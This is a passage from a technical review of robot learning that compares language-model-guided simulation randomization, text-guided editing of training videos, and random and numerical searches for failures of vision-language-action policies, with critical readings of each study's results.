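DexSim2Real, the method with which Zeng and colleagues outperformed DrEureka, sets the simulation parameters in a loop between a vision-language model and the numerical search CMA-ES:

1. Draw values for friction, mass, lighting, texture noise and camera position, and render an image of the scene.
2. Show the image to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, together with photographs of the real scene. Ask for a realism score from 1 to 10 that considers lighting, texture, geometry and physical plausibility.
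3. Let CMA-ES shift the distribution towards values with high scores.
4. Repeat for 10 to 15 rounds of 20 images each, then train the policy on the resulting distribution.

GPT-4V returns one number per image. Unlike GPT-4 in DrEureka, it never proposes a value for friction or explains a range. The search maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\theta}\big[s(\xi)\big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(p_\theta),$$

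where $s(\xi)$ is the realism score, $\mathcal{H}$ is again the entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Tiboni and colleagues also rewarded entropy, but their limit on it was the policy's success rate. Here no policy runs until the search is over, which keeps the search cheap. It adds about 2 hours of graphics-processor time to 48 hours of training.

Zeng and colleagues replaced this part of their system with alternatives and kept the rest, including the touch sensors and the training curriculum.

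| How the system chose the parameters | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 65.8% |
| CMA-ES with random scores | 67.1% |
| Automatic adjustment | 69.3% |
| CMA-ES with realism scores, no entropy term | 71.6% |
| CMA-ES with realism scores and entropy term | 78.2% |

The second row is the most informative because the search and budget were the same. Replacing random scores with GPT-4V's raised success by 11 points, so GPT-4V's scores clearly contain useful information. Three paraphrases of the question changed success by less than 1.9%, so its exact wording mattered little.

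The 13-point lead over DrEureka is hard to interpret because the table has no row for the rest of the system with DrEureka's ranges. With hand-set ranges, the rest of the system did as well as DrEureka (65.1%). Removing touch lowered the score by 8.1 points and removing the curriculum lowered it by 9.3, so either could account for much of the lead. The 78.2% may also be slightly too high, because it is the best result from the four values of $\lambda$ that the researchers tried. The others gave 72.3 to 76.8%.

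### Is a realistic look the right target?

Realism alone was not enough in these experiments, as success fell by 6.6 points without the entropy term. The method works by removing implausible scenes, such as nearly dark ones, while keeping most of the variety. Its final distribution still had 82% of the entropy of the initial uniform one.

A realistic image also gives little information about dynamics. Zeng and colleagues report that their search reduced the average error in friction from 0.35 to 0.08, but they don't explain how. A score for a still image could guide the choice of friction only if the image showed something like a failed grasp or an object that had slid.

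A realism score also does not encourage spatial variation, which helped the policies of Jin and colleagues more than changes in appearance. The score can reflect geometry, since an image from the wrong angle will not match the photograph. But it is higher when the simulated table matches the photographed one, so it does not favor a range of other heights. Similarly, if someone took all the reference photographs at noon, evening light would score poorly even though the robot will have to work in it.

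The score is best understood as an easier substitute for trials on the robot. Garcia and colleagues checked that their substitute, cube localization, predicted how well policies would do. The equivalent check here would be to train policies on several distributions with different realism scores and compare their success on the real robot. Zeng and colleagues report that the average score rose from 4.2 to 7.8, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot show how closely visual realism is related to policy success.

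### Rebuilding a real failure and varying it

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, start from failures on a real robot arm. Their policy is π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models in the earlier LIBERO tests. The system works through six steps:

1. A success test picks out the failed rollouts. A simple program finds the moments when the camera images change most and arranges frames from two cameras in order of time.
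2. GPT-5.5 examines the frames and reports the earliest visible cause of the failure. It names the object, the step that failed, the type of failure and one to three relevant factors from a list.
3. Software rebuilds the scene in simulation from a phone video of the workspace and close-up images of the objects.
4. A fixed table converts the diagnosis into parameters to vary. The simulator draws these near their values in the failed rollout and changes the others little or not at all.
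5. The current policy runs in the varied scenes. If it succeeds in more than 70% of rollouts, the system rejects the diagnosis and tries again. After three rejections in a row it falls back on broad randomization.
6. The policy trains in the accepted scenes, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

The language model's part is therefore the diagnosis. People wrote the table, which includes these entries:

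| Diagnosis | Parameters to vary |
|---|---|
| Object slips during the grasp | friction, mass, contact settings, speed of the closing gripper |
| Collision with a nearby object | amount of clutter, position of the obstacle |
| Wrong object grasped | similar objects, colour, texture, objects that hide the target |
| Target hidden from view | camera position, lighting, position of whatever hides it |

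In the bowl task, an arm scores zero whether it picks up the wrong bowl or closes its gripper beside the right one. The video shows which failure occurred. The first would lead to training with similar objects, and the second to training with different bowl positions. An algorithm that receives only success rates would have to try many parameters to find this difference.

GPT-5.5 correctly identified both the failed step and its cause in 69 of 80 failed rollouts, and in 74 after a second attempt. Of the six it still misdiagnosed, four were caused by small camera shifts and two by lighting changes. Missing camera shifts is a serious weakness because moving the camera was the most damaging change in the tests of Cui and colleagues. On a public collection of robot failures, the best of several models found the right cause only 65% of the time.

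The check in step 5 catches some wrong diagnoses but cannot confirm a correct one, because the policy may do badly in the rebuilt scene due to a fault in the reconstruction. One policy hung a cup on a rack in 80% of real trials but only 20% of simulated ones, so almost any diagnosis for that task would pass the check. Across 24 policies, real and simulated success rates were clearly correlated (0.76), but they often differed by 30 percentage points or more.

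Yu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 20 real trials per task in ordinary conditions and 20 in conditions like those of earlier failures. They allowed one hour to prepare the training data for each method.

| Training | Ordinary conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| New human demonstrations of the failed cases | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| Rebuilt scenes, broad randomization | 87.5% | 77.5% |
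| Rebuilt scenes, variation chosen by diagnosis | 93.8% | 90.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the distribution of simulated scenes, so they are a direct comparison of targeted and broad variation. In failure conditions, the targeted version succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts and the broad version in 62. This is fairly good evidence for targeting, although the experiments used a single random seed.

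This test is weaker evidence for the value of the language model. The failure conditions consisted mainly of objects turned by 30 to 60 degrees, whereas the original demonstrations had turned them by at most 30. Camera, lighting and textures normally stayed the same. A fixed rule to vary the positions and angles of the objects around each failure might have done as well, but Yu and colleagues did not test one. They did test other kinds of failure on a fruit-picking task. Success rose from 55 to 90% under changed lighting and from 25 to 70% among irrelevant objects, but they did not include a broad-randomization baseline.

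Targeting can also have side effects. In another experiment, a policy's success rate at placing a cup on a coaster dropped from 60% to 50% after one round of training, then rose to 90% after a second round that used the new failures.

### Targeting failures without a language model

A year earlier, *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) turned failures into training data without using a language model to choose the scenes. The robot uses a network to predict how a skill, such as a push, will change the relations between objects, and a planner chooses skills based on these predictions. In one failure, the robot put small capsules into cups but did not predict that the capsules would move with the cups.

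When the observed relations differ from the predicted ones, the system generates 20 new simulated examples. Each scene must have the same relations as the scene before the failure, such as a capsule inside a cup, and each action must be one whose outcome the network is unsure about. The search improves all 20 examples together. It moves scene $s_i$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[k(s_j,s_i)\,\nabla_{s_j}\ln P(R \mid s_j) + \nabla_{s_j}k(s_j,s_i)\Big],$$

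where $M$ is the number of scenes, $P(R \mid s_j)$ is the predicted probability that scene $s_j$ has the required relations $R$, and $k$ measures how similar two scenes are. The first term pulls the scenes towards the required relations. The second pushes similar scenes apart, so the search doesn't produce 20 copies of one arrangement. A similar calculation chooses the actions.

After retraining, the robot organized a simulated table successfully in 86% of trials, compared with 48% for a baseline that Huang and colleagues call domain randomization. That baseline varied the objects and surroundings but kept the actions constant, while the full method chose the actions too. The 38-point difference therefore combines two effects, and it can't show how much came from choosing better scenes. The other baselines help to interpret it:

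| Added training data | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 2,000 examples of the original kind | 16% |
| Same goal, each example improved separately | 45% |
| Random scenes, constant actions | 48% |
| Same goal, random proposals accepted or rejected | 53% |
| Full method, 20 examples | 86% |

Adding data without targeting the failure hardly helped, even with 100 times as many examples. Targeting the failure did help, but two searches with the same goal as the full method did about as well as the randomization baseline. They also produced less varied actions, which Huang and colleagues see as one reason they succeeded less often than the full method.

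This method still relies on meaningful relations, such as "inside" and "in contact", that people defined in advance. The system can recognise that a capsule is in a cup and keep it there while changing the rest of the arrangement. It cannot target a failure whose cause is not among the predefined relations, and it varies only the objects' positions, not their friction or balance.

### Learning from training results and real trials

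In *Eurekaverse* (2024), a language model writes terrain courses as code, and a robot trains on them in simulation. The model revises the courses as the robot's policy improves. Because the model writes code, it can add an obstacle that no existing parameter describes, which an algorithm that widens the ranges of listed parameters cannot do.

The disadvantage is that feedback takes a lot of computation, because finding out whether a course is useful requires training a policy on it. Li and colleagues report that a full run costs about $15 in language-model calls but takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors. That is 192 processor-hours, nearly 100 times as many as DexSim2Real's search uses, although the method measures learning directly instead of judging images.

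*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) gives control of the simulator to a language model that writes and runs code. The model writes individual test scenes instead of setting randomization ranges. It also improves a toolbox of functions for perception and movement, rather than training a neural network. To carry out a task, a language model writes a short program that uses these functions.

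SimEX has two stages. In the first, the model generates 24 to 32 scenes per round, varying the goal, the objects, their mass and friction, and their placement. It writes a success test for each scene, looks for a systematic weakness, and repairs the toolbox. In the second stage, the robot runs five trials. After each trial, the system replays the same program in simulation, and the model edits the simulator until the replay reproduces the behaviour that mattered. The model then tries several repairs in the edited simulator before the next trial. SimOpt also used a few real rollouts to correct a simulator, but it measured the mismatch numerically, whereas SimEX relies on the model's judgement.

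On a real robot with two arms, the final toolboxes succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The best competing method succeeded in 3. The researchers used a second, independently built simulator in place of the real robot to test parts of the method, with 175 rollouts per entry:

| Method | Plates | Towels | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only, no trials in the second simulator | 27% | 36% | 1% |
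| Five trials, but no broad search for weaknesses beforehand | 60% | 47% | 24% |
| Both stages, but repairs not tested in simulation | 79% | 39% | 58% |
| Full method | 94% | 67% | 85% |

Searching for weaknesses beforehand helped a great deal, but Hu and colleagues compared it with practice on a fixed target, not with practice on randomly chosen masses, frictions and positions. The results show that broad practice is useful but leave open whether a language model has to choose what to practice.

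### Separating knowledge from feedback

Hu and colleagues repeated the SimEX barcode tests with four language models, so SimEX allows the most direct comparison of how much feedback and the model's own knowledge each contribute.

| Language model | First stage only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 67% |
| Opus 5 | 2% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1% | 85% |

Without trials in the second simulator, every model failed almost completely, and the stronger ones had no advantage. With five trials, all of them did well, and results differed by up to 18 points depending on the model. On these tasks, most of the gain depended on feedback from the target environment, and the model's ability affected how well it used that feedback. The models also wrote and repaired the code, so the differences between them do not measure how well they choose variations.

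For DexSim2Real and F4R, the two contributions are harder to separate. Using random scores in DexSim2Real removes both the photographs and GPT-4V's interpretation of them. A numerical comparison of rendered and real images would remove only the interpretation. In F4R, the rebuilt scene accounts for much of the improvement. With broad randomization, it raised success in failure conditions from 26% to 78%. The diagnosis added 12.5 points, but a simple rule about object positions might have produced part of that gain. Fail2Progress shows that feedback can produce a large improvement without a language model choosing the scenes, if people have already named the relations that matter.

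## Changing a scene's appearance and contents by description

The systems in the previous section mostly vary things that a simulator already has settings for. Many other changes, such as a checked tablecloth, a chipped bowl or a different kitchen, have no such setting. Image generators can now produce them from a phrase, and researchers use the results to train policies. Before these generators existed, people wrote rules to vary a scene by the kind of place it shows.

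### Context rules before language models

Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, trained a network on synthetic images to find cars in real street photographs. Ordinary domain randomization puts cars, trees and signs at random positions in front of a random photograph. Prakash and colleagues drew each image in four steps instead:

1. Pick one of about 20 scenarios, such as a rural road with two lanes.
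2. Draw settings for the whole scene, including the curve of the road, the time of day and the camera angle.
3. Lay curves through the scene, one for each lane, pavement and roadside strip.
4. Place objects at random along the curves where they belong, so that vehicles go in lanes, pedestrians on pavements and houses beside the road.

In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a scene is

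$$p(\text{scene}) = p(s)\; p(g \mid s)\; \prod_i p(c_i \mid g)\; \prod_j p(o_j \mid c_{i(j)}),$$

where $s$ is the scenario, $g$ the settings, $c_i$ the curves, $o_j$ the objects, and $c_{i(j)}$ the curve on which object $j$ stands. In ordinary randomization, an object's position does not depend on any curve.

The test used 7,500 real photographs. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

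| Training images | Number | Easy cars | Easy and moderate | All, including hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |
| Synthetic copies of some of the real streets | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Scenes from a realistic video game | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |

Structure helped most with hard cars, which are small or partly hidden. A few grey pixels are easier to recognise as a car when they are on a road. More random images did not make up for the missing context. On a smaller set of photographs with hard cars, training on 100,000 random images gave a score of 25.6, while training on 1,000 structured ones gave 43.7.

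The structured images also had more realistic surfaces, so the table does not isolate the effect of context. However, accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced only the streets around the cars with random photographs. The earlier *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), by some of the same researchers, deliberately gave up realism and listed scene structure as something to try next.

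Rules can also be too strict. When Prakash and colleagues forced every car to stay in a lane, the detector became worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets.

*URDFormer* (Chen, Walsman and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar restriction to a robot that opens and closes cabinets. A network predicted the positions of the doors, drawers and handles from one photograph, and software built a simulated copy. The software then swapped in other doors and handles and generated new textures, but kept the overall arrangement. Policies trained this way succeeded in 39 of 50 trials on five real cabinets. Policies trained on cabinets with random arrangements succeeded in 9, with 7 successes in 10 trials on a cabinet with a single drawer and none in 30 trials on three more complicated cabinets. Some of the first method's advantage must come from the photograph, which showed what the real cabinet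 looked like.

### From a phrase to a training scene

Newer systems replace hand-written rules with descriptions. They differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. A person or a language model writes a description, such as "a checked tablecloth".
2. Software picks a matching object from a library, or a generator produces a texture, an image, a video or a 3D scene.
3. A person or a program checks the result.
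4. The system keeps the recorded robot actions if they would still work in the new scene. Otherwise it generates new ones.

In *WorldComposer* (2026), a language model receives a room's type and a short description of the room, then writes an editing instruction of one to three sentences. A generator then changes the room in 3D. One automatic check makes sure the robot still has a usable work surface. Another compares images of the old and new rooms from eight camera positions. If the images are too similar, the language model writes a new instruction.

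### When recorded actions remain valid

A recorded demonstration is a series of pairs $(o_t, a_t)$, each with an observation and the action that the robot took at that moment. Editing the video replaces $o_t$ with a new image $\tilde{o}_t$ and leaves $a_t$ alone. This is valid if a robot that repeated the same actions in the edited scene would still complete the task in the instruction. These are some possible edits to the bowl task:

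| Edit | Would the recorded actions still work? | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth | Yes | Nothing |
| Red bowl instead of black | Yes | The colour in the instruction |
| Extra mug on the table | Only if the arm does not hit it | Nothing |
| Second black bowl | Only if the arm does not hit it | The instruction, if it now fits both bowls |
| Wet bowl | Perhaps not, because it may slip | The grip, if it slips |
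| Bowl moved by 10 cm | No, the gripper closes beside it | The actions |
| Table lowered by 8 cm | No, the gripper closes above the bowl | The actions |

In a simulator, an engineer can apply this test by replaying the actions in the edited scene, but a real recording doesn't allow that, so researchers rely on indirect checks. In *Semantically Controllable Augmentations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, Chen, Mandi and colleagues (2024) remove an added object if it overlaps in the image with the object to pick up or its destination, and assume that the arm will not hit anything else. A jug halfway between the bowl and the plate would pass this check, and a policy trained on the edited video could learn to move straight through jugs.

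When an edit moves the bowl, the system needs new actions. *SAGE* (2026) generates a new room, repositions the objects that matter to the task, then generates robot actions for the new layout. Other systems use a control program that looks up each object's position before moving, so the same program works wherever the bowl is.

### Text-guided edits against random ones

The 2024 work by Chen, Mandi and colleagues builds on three earlier projects and shows how researchers first applied text-to-image models to robot recordings. For small datasets, a person outlines the object to pick up and its destination. For thousands of recordings, automatic segmentation does this instead. The image model then repaints the outlined areas according to prompts that name colours and materials, such as marble or wood. To replace a basket with a bucket, software first places a 3D model of a bucket in the scene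 so that its size and shape match the camera's view, then updates the instruction. The prompts have to be specific, because "a mouse" gave unrealistic results when the intended object was a computer mouse.

The researchers compared these edits with random ones in simulation. The random edits used objects cut out of ordinary photographs, or whole photographs as backgrounds. They trained CLIPort, a network that follows written instructions, on five pick-and-place tasks with 10 demonstrations per task. The table gives its average success across the five tasks.

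| Edits to the training images | New surroundings | New object to pick up | New destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 67.0% | 40.8% |
| Random distractors added | 36.2% | 64.0% | 51.8% |
| Random backgrounds | 62.2% | 52.7% | 9.9% |
| Random cut-outs added or replacing objects | 39.8% | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| Text-guided edits | 57.0% | 77.7% | 83.9% |

Text-guided edits clearly beat random distractors, but the comparison is uneven. Distractors only add clutter, while text-guided edits also change the background, the object and the destination. Random backgrounds did slightly better than text-guided edits in new surroundings, but did badly with new destinations, which they never vary.

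The random cut-outs are a fairer comparison because they can also replace the object and the destination. Text-guided edits outperformed the cut-outs by 13 to 28 points with 10 demonstrations, but by only 2 to 12 points with 100. Realistic edits therefore seem to help most when there are few demonstrations. Much of the benefit comes from varying the right part of the scene.

The researchers compared the network's chosen pick-up and drop-off points in real scenes with the correct ones. Text-guided edits raised accuracy from 38 to 80% in new surroundings, from 10 to 46% with new objects to pick up, and from 8 to 54% with new destinations. The baseline used no edits, so the comparison can't show whether random cut-outs would have done as well.

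### A library of textures and a ban on lookalikes

In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language to build a library of textures in advance, and the simulator picks one at random for each demonstration. They collected 1,000 descriptions of surfaces from a language model and the web. An image generator made 20 textures for each description, and filtering that involved people reduced these 20,000 to 11,000. Along with the texture, the simulator randomly chooses the lighting, the table height and some irrelevant objects. It also varies the wording of the instruction.

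The irrelevant objects come from a set of 731 objects in 147 categories. The simulator leaves out any that are visually or semantically similar to an object in the task, because they might confuse the policy. In training, this prevents demonstrations in which the instruction fits two objects.

The rule also removes useful cases. The second bowl in the LIBERO task would violate it, even though "the black bowl next to the plate" still identifies the right one. A policy trained without lookalikes gets no practice in telling the bowls apart, and a tester using the same generator would not discover this gap. *SimFoundry* (2026) has a similar filter, with prompts that exclude "weird or unusual" variants, such as a banana with a red skin, and objects that seem implausible in the scene. Someone looking for failures might start with the rejected objects.

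To measure the effect on policies, Chen, Chen and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models, RDT and π0, on 9,600 simulated demonstrations of 32 tasks, with or without variation. They then trained the models on new tasks using demonstrations without variation and tested them in varied scenes.

| Extra training on the 32 tasks | RDT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Without variation | 14.6% | 24.9% |
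| With variation | 24.8% | 29.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of about 30% over the models with no extra training. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the amount of data is the same. In that comparison, variation added 10 points for RDT and 4 for π0, although π0 got worse on two of the eight tasks. The gain extended to tasks that the models had learned only in plain scenes.

The researchers trained RDT on 10 real demonstrations per task, with or without 1,000 varied simulated ones, and tested it on a real two-armed robot. The simulated data raised average success from 29.5 to 43.0% on a plain table with a familiar background, and from 9.0 to 42.0% with an unfamiliar background and clutter. These figures combine the effects of more data and more variation. Jin and colleagues later used the same simulator with a different model and found that variation helped even when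 the number of demonstrations stayed the same.

### Redrawing a recorded demonstration

Text-guided edits to single images can flicker from one frame to the next or differ between cameras. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ReShoot*, redraw the whole video instead, with a black bowl as their leading example:

1. A vision-language model describes the recorded scene and rewrites the description with one change, such as a red metal bowl.
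2. Software reduces every frame to outlines.
3. A video generator draws new frames from the outlines and the new description, for both the fixed camera and the one on the robot's wrist.
4. Another model sharpens the frames.
5. The vision-language model rewrites the instruction so that it asks for the red metal bowl.

The recorded actions stay the same. The outlines keep the bowl and the gripper roughly where they were, so each new frame should still match its action.

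The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT either on recorded LIBERO demonstrations alone or on an equal mixture of recorded and redrawn ones, for the same number of steps. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the two policies succeeded about equally often, 96.9% of the time with recorded data alone and 96.5% with the mixture. On a sample of 2,395 disturbed scenes from LIBERO-Plus, the mixture raised the success rate from 82.3% to 85.5%.

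The largest gain, 22.5 points, was in scenes with a changed camera position, which ReShoot never edits. Success rose by 12.1 points under sensor noise and by about 7 with new background textures. It did not rise under changed lighting, even though the edited descriptions often mentioned light. Success with reworded instructions fell more than in any other category. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to step 5, which had changed the wording in 26 to 48% of the redrawn demonstrations, depending on the group of tasks.

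The camera result makes more sense given that the generator receives only outlines and text, so it has to generate every colour and surface from scratch, including those the description leaves unchanged. The redrawn frames differed from the recording at least as much away from the edited object as on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method behaves like domain randomization, with the description only suggesting a direction for the changes. The outlines also drift slightly in the redrawn videos, which might have much the same effect as a small camera movement.

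About a fifth of the edits left the description unchanged, and the researchers kept those videos in the training data. This weakens the case that the choice of words produced the gains. Redrawing every video from its original description would show how much the edits add, but the researchers did not report this test.

Their experiments on real robots are better evidence that naming a particular change helps. In the first, an arm learned from 43 demonstrations with a red cube. The researchers then redrew each demonstration with a blue cube and changed the instruction. When both cubes were on the table and the instruction was for the blue one, the original policy failed in all 21 trials, while the policy trained with the redrawn demonstrations succeeded in 9. The new policy succeeded less often with the red cube, in 10 of 20 trials against 14, but this difference could be chance. In the second,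 another arm was trained on four tasks with black objects only. With objects in new colours, success rose from 0 to 19 of 40 trials.

In both cases, the researchers knew which property would change and made sure the new videos covered it. They did not compare the method with simple random colour shifts. Such a shift could turn a red cube blue, but it would also recolour the rest of the image, and the instruction would no longer match. It would have little effect on the black objects, because black has no hue to shift.

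### Photorealism and the choice of variation

A single prompt can change both which variations a policy sees and how realistic they look. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains from prompts, and most of that gain probably comes from realism.

In DemoFoundry, the language model GPT-6 Astra rebuilds a scene from a photograph and writes a program that performs the task. The simulator runs the program with the objects in different positions and records a plain-looking video along with the robot's actions. A video generator then turns this video into a realistic one. The user varies the appearance by editing the generator's prompt.

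The researchers compared this with conventional domain randomization, setting up the materials, background colours and lighting in the simulator by hand. Both methods included the three kinds of change in the test. A real robot then tried to put an object on a tray 30 times in each condition.

| Change in the real scene | Manually configured randomization | Prompt-controlled rendering |
|---|---|---|
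| Green bottle | 5 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Background colour | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Lighting | 2 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

The two policies trained on the same kinds of change, so a better choice of what to vary cannot easily explain the gap. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports realism as the explanation. They trained π0.5 on either plain or realistic videos of the same 50 simulated demonstrations per task, without the prompted changes. Average success on three real tasks was 27.8% with the plain videos and 60.0% with the realistic ones. It was 44.4% with videos from a version of the generator that lacked their extra training.

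However, the plain videos had simplified materials and backgrounds, so they were a weak baseline. An ordinary simulator with good textures might have closed part of the gap, since medium image quality was nearly enough in Jin and colleagues' tests. The generator may also have added variety of its own, as in ReShoot.

Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, found a case where realism hardly mattered. They edited real recordings, using masks to keep the robot and the objects in the task unchanged. One baseline filled the rest of the image with simple visual noise, and another, RoboEngine, used generated backgrounds. Both baselines used the same amount of data and training, and each figure below comes from 150 trials on a real robot.

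| Unprotected part of the image | Original scene | Irrelevant objects added | Steel table surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Generated backgrounds (RoboEngine) | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Augmentron | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |

When irrelevant objects were present, noise did about as well as the generated backgrounds, and it did somewhat better in the other two conditions. Augmentron's method did best. It generates a scene once and shows it consistently from every camera, but it also had 1.5 times as much training data as the baselines. Tandon and colleagues trained only one policy per method, so small differences may be due to chance.

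A fairer test of the method replaced half of the real recordings with edited ones, keeping the total amount of data constant. The success rate with irrelevant objects on the table rose from 18.0% to 45.3%.

The results of DemoFoundry and Augmentron are compatible if realism matters mainly for the parts of an image the policy has to use. In Augmentron's experiments, the gripper and the objects came from a real camera in every version, and noise replaced only what the policy should ignore. In DemoFoundry's plain videos, the gripper and the objects looked artificial too. For the bowl task, this would mean that the bowl, the plate and the gripper should look real, while the tablecloth could have almost any pattern.

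## Finding failures by random sampling and numerical search

Testing a finished policy requires scenes in which it fails, and the simplest way to find them is to draw scenes at random. Numerical searches improve on this by using each result to choose later scenes. Any method that chooses tests by their meaning has to do better than both with the same number of rollouts.

### How many rollouts a random search needs

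Suppose that a policy fails in a share $p$ of randomly drawn scenes. One rollout then succeeds with probability $1-p$, and all of $n$ rollouts succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Failure rate $p$ | 10 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
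| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

The formula also gives how confident a tester can be after an unbroken run of successes. To be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 4,603 successes in a row. At 20 seconds per rollout, that takes about 26 hours on one processor, which is practical in simulation but hardly practical on a real robot.

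A failure can be rare because random sampling seldom draws the conditions that cause it. Evening light, in the earlier example, appears in about one random draw in 625. If the bowl policy fails in 80% of rollouts under that light, then $p$ is 0.8/625, or about 0.13%, and a random search needs about 2,340 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A tester who already suspected the light could set it directly and have a 96% chance of seeing the failure within two rollouts.

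### Random scenes for vision-language-action models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, generated 18,604 random scenes to test seven early vision-language-action models. Their program randomly chooses the type, position and orientation of the objects in the task, then adds irrelevant objects. It can also change the lighting brightness and the camera's position and angle. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one object on another and putting one object into another.

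Random sampling easily found failures, because even the best model picked up the right object in only 34% of scenes. To look for the causes, which were harder to find, the researchers reran each of the 1,434 cases in which a model had succeeded, three times with different light and three times with a different camera pose. When they made the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, 61% of the rollouts still succeeded. When they moved the camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 5° around each axis, only 34% did. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since a policy that succeeded once by luck can fail the next time even in the same scene.

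Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared scenes in which the irrelevant objects resembled the target, such as drink cans of other brands, with scenes in which they did not, and found no significant difference in success. The models failed so often that a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a lookalike, such as the second bowl, must make a task harder.

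With 1,000 scenes per task, the target object appeared in every region of the table. This kind of coverage is easy to measure but shows little about which combinations were tested, such as a bowl at the far edge under dim light. It can also miss failures within a single region. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested an eye-surgery robot's software and found that visiting every grid cell did not reveal all the ways it could fail within those cells.

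### Failures that no policy could avoid

Sampling from wider ranges produces more unusual scenes, but also more scenes in which the task is impossible. Suppose a scene has 25 parameters and each random value has a 90% chance of leaving the task possible. If the parameters act independently, only $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, of the scenes are solvable. Any policy will fail in the rest, so those failures don't help identify its weaknesses.

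People can exclude some impossible scenes in advance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues listed object pairs that make no sense, such as an apple inside a drink can, and kept objects at least 15 cm apart. Jiang and colleagues chose parameters that rule out many impossible cases. Their robot holds a needle that must always pass through the same small opening in the eye. They draw two angles and a depth for a needle that already passes through the opening, then check that the motors can reach that position. Drawing a position for each motor instead would usually produce a needle that misses the opening.

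For other scenes, a tester has to check whether the task is possible. *WorldFailBench* runs a planning program in many of its scenes first and keeps only those in which the planner succeeds. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses a second learned policy. In its method, PAIRED, a program designs environments, and its reward is the difference between the two policies' returns. If the task is impossible, both policies fail and the reward is zero. The reward is highest when one policy succeeds and the other fails, and that success proves the task is possible. PAIRED generates training environments, but a tester could use the same comparison.

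### Learning where a policy fails

Random sampling ignores its own results, so a failure with the bowl at the left edge doesn't make the next test any more likely to look there. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, train a small model on the tests already run and use it to choose the next one. The search generates a set of candidate scenes and gives each the score

$$\alpha\, \hat{p} + (1-\alpha)\, d,$$

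where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$, between 0 and 1, measures how different the scene is from all earlier tests. The policy runs in the scene with the highest score. The weight $\alpha$ rises from near 0 to 0.85 during the search, so early tests spread out and later ones concentrate on likely failures.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models on picking up one of seven objects. The largest effect was on GR00T-N1.6, whose success rate fell from 64.4% in scenes from a baseline to 34.7% in scenes chosen by the search, so the search found nearly twice as many of that model's failures in the same number of tests. But each scene gets only one rollout, and the algorithm has no step for removing impossible scenes. If an object lay out of reach, the search would place more objects there.

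The term for difference matters because a search that only maximizes failures tends to find the same one repeatedly. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, using a program that detects cars in street images. With both of their methods for spreading out the tests, 24% of the chosen scenes were failures. Without them, 32% were, but the failures were much more alike, and the share of severe ones fell from 3% to 1%.

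Parashar and colleagues also tested a robot policy for grasping a can, with 19 parameters for object positions, clutter and the camera. Without a term for exploration, their search found about as many failures as random sampling. They attribute this to the pass-or-fail result, which does not show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. The search therefore depended heavily on which failures appeared in its first few tests.

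### How Q-DEG searches for different failures

Q-DEG, the method of Zhao and colleagues from October 2026, combines a search for failures with an archive that keeps many different kinds of scene. This is a quality diversity search. For each LIBERO task, it varies the 25 numbers introduced earlier, from object positions to the colour of reflections, and repeats six steps:

1. CMA-ES, the search that shifts a bell-shaped distribution towards high-scoring candidates, proposes eight scenes. It starts near LIBERO's default settings.
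2. An optimization program repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction.
3. The policy runs four times in each scene. The program records the share of failures, but counts it as zero if all four rollouts fail.
4. The program reads the policy's internal activations at the start of each rollout. These are the 1,024 to 4,096 numbers in the last layer before the part that produces actions. It averages them over the four rollouts and compresses them to two numbers, which assign the scene to one cell in a 100 × 100 grid.
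5. The archive stores the scene in that cell. CMA-ES receives a score that depends on both the failure rate and what the cell already contains.
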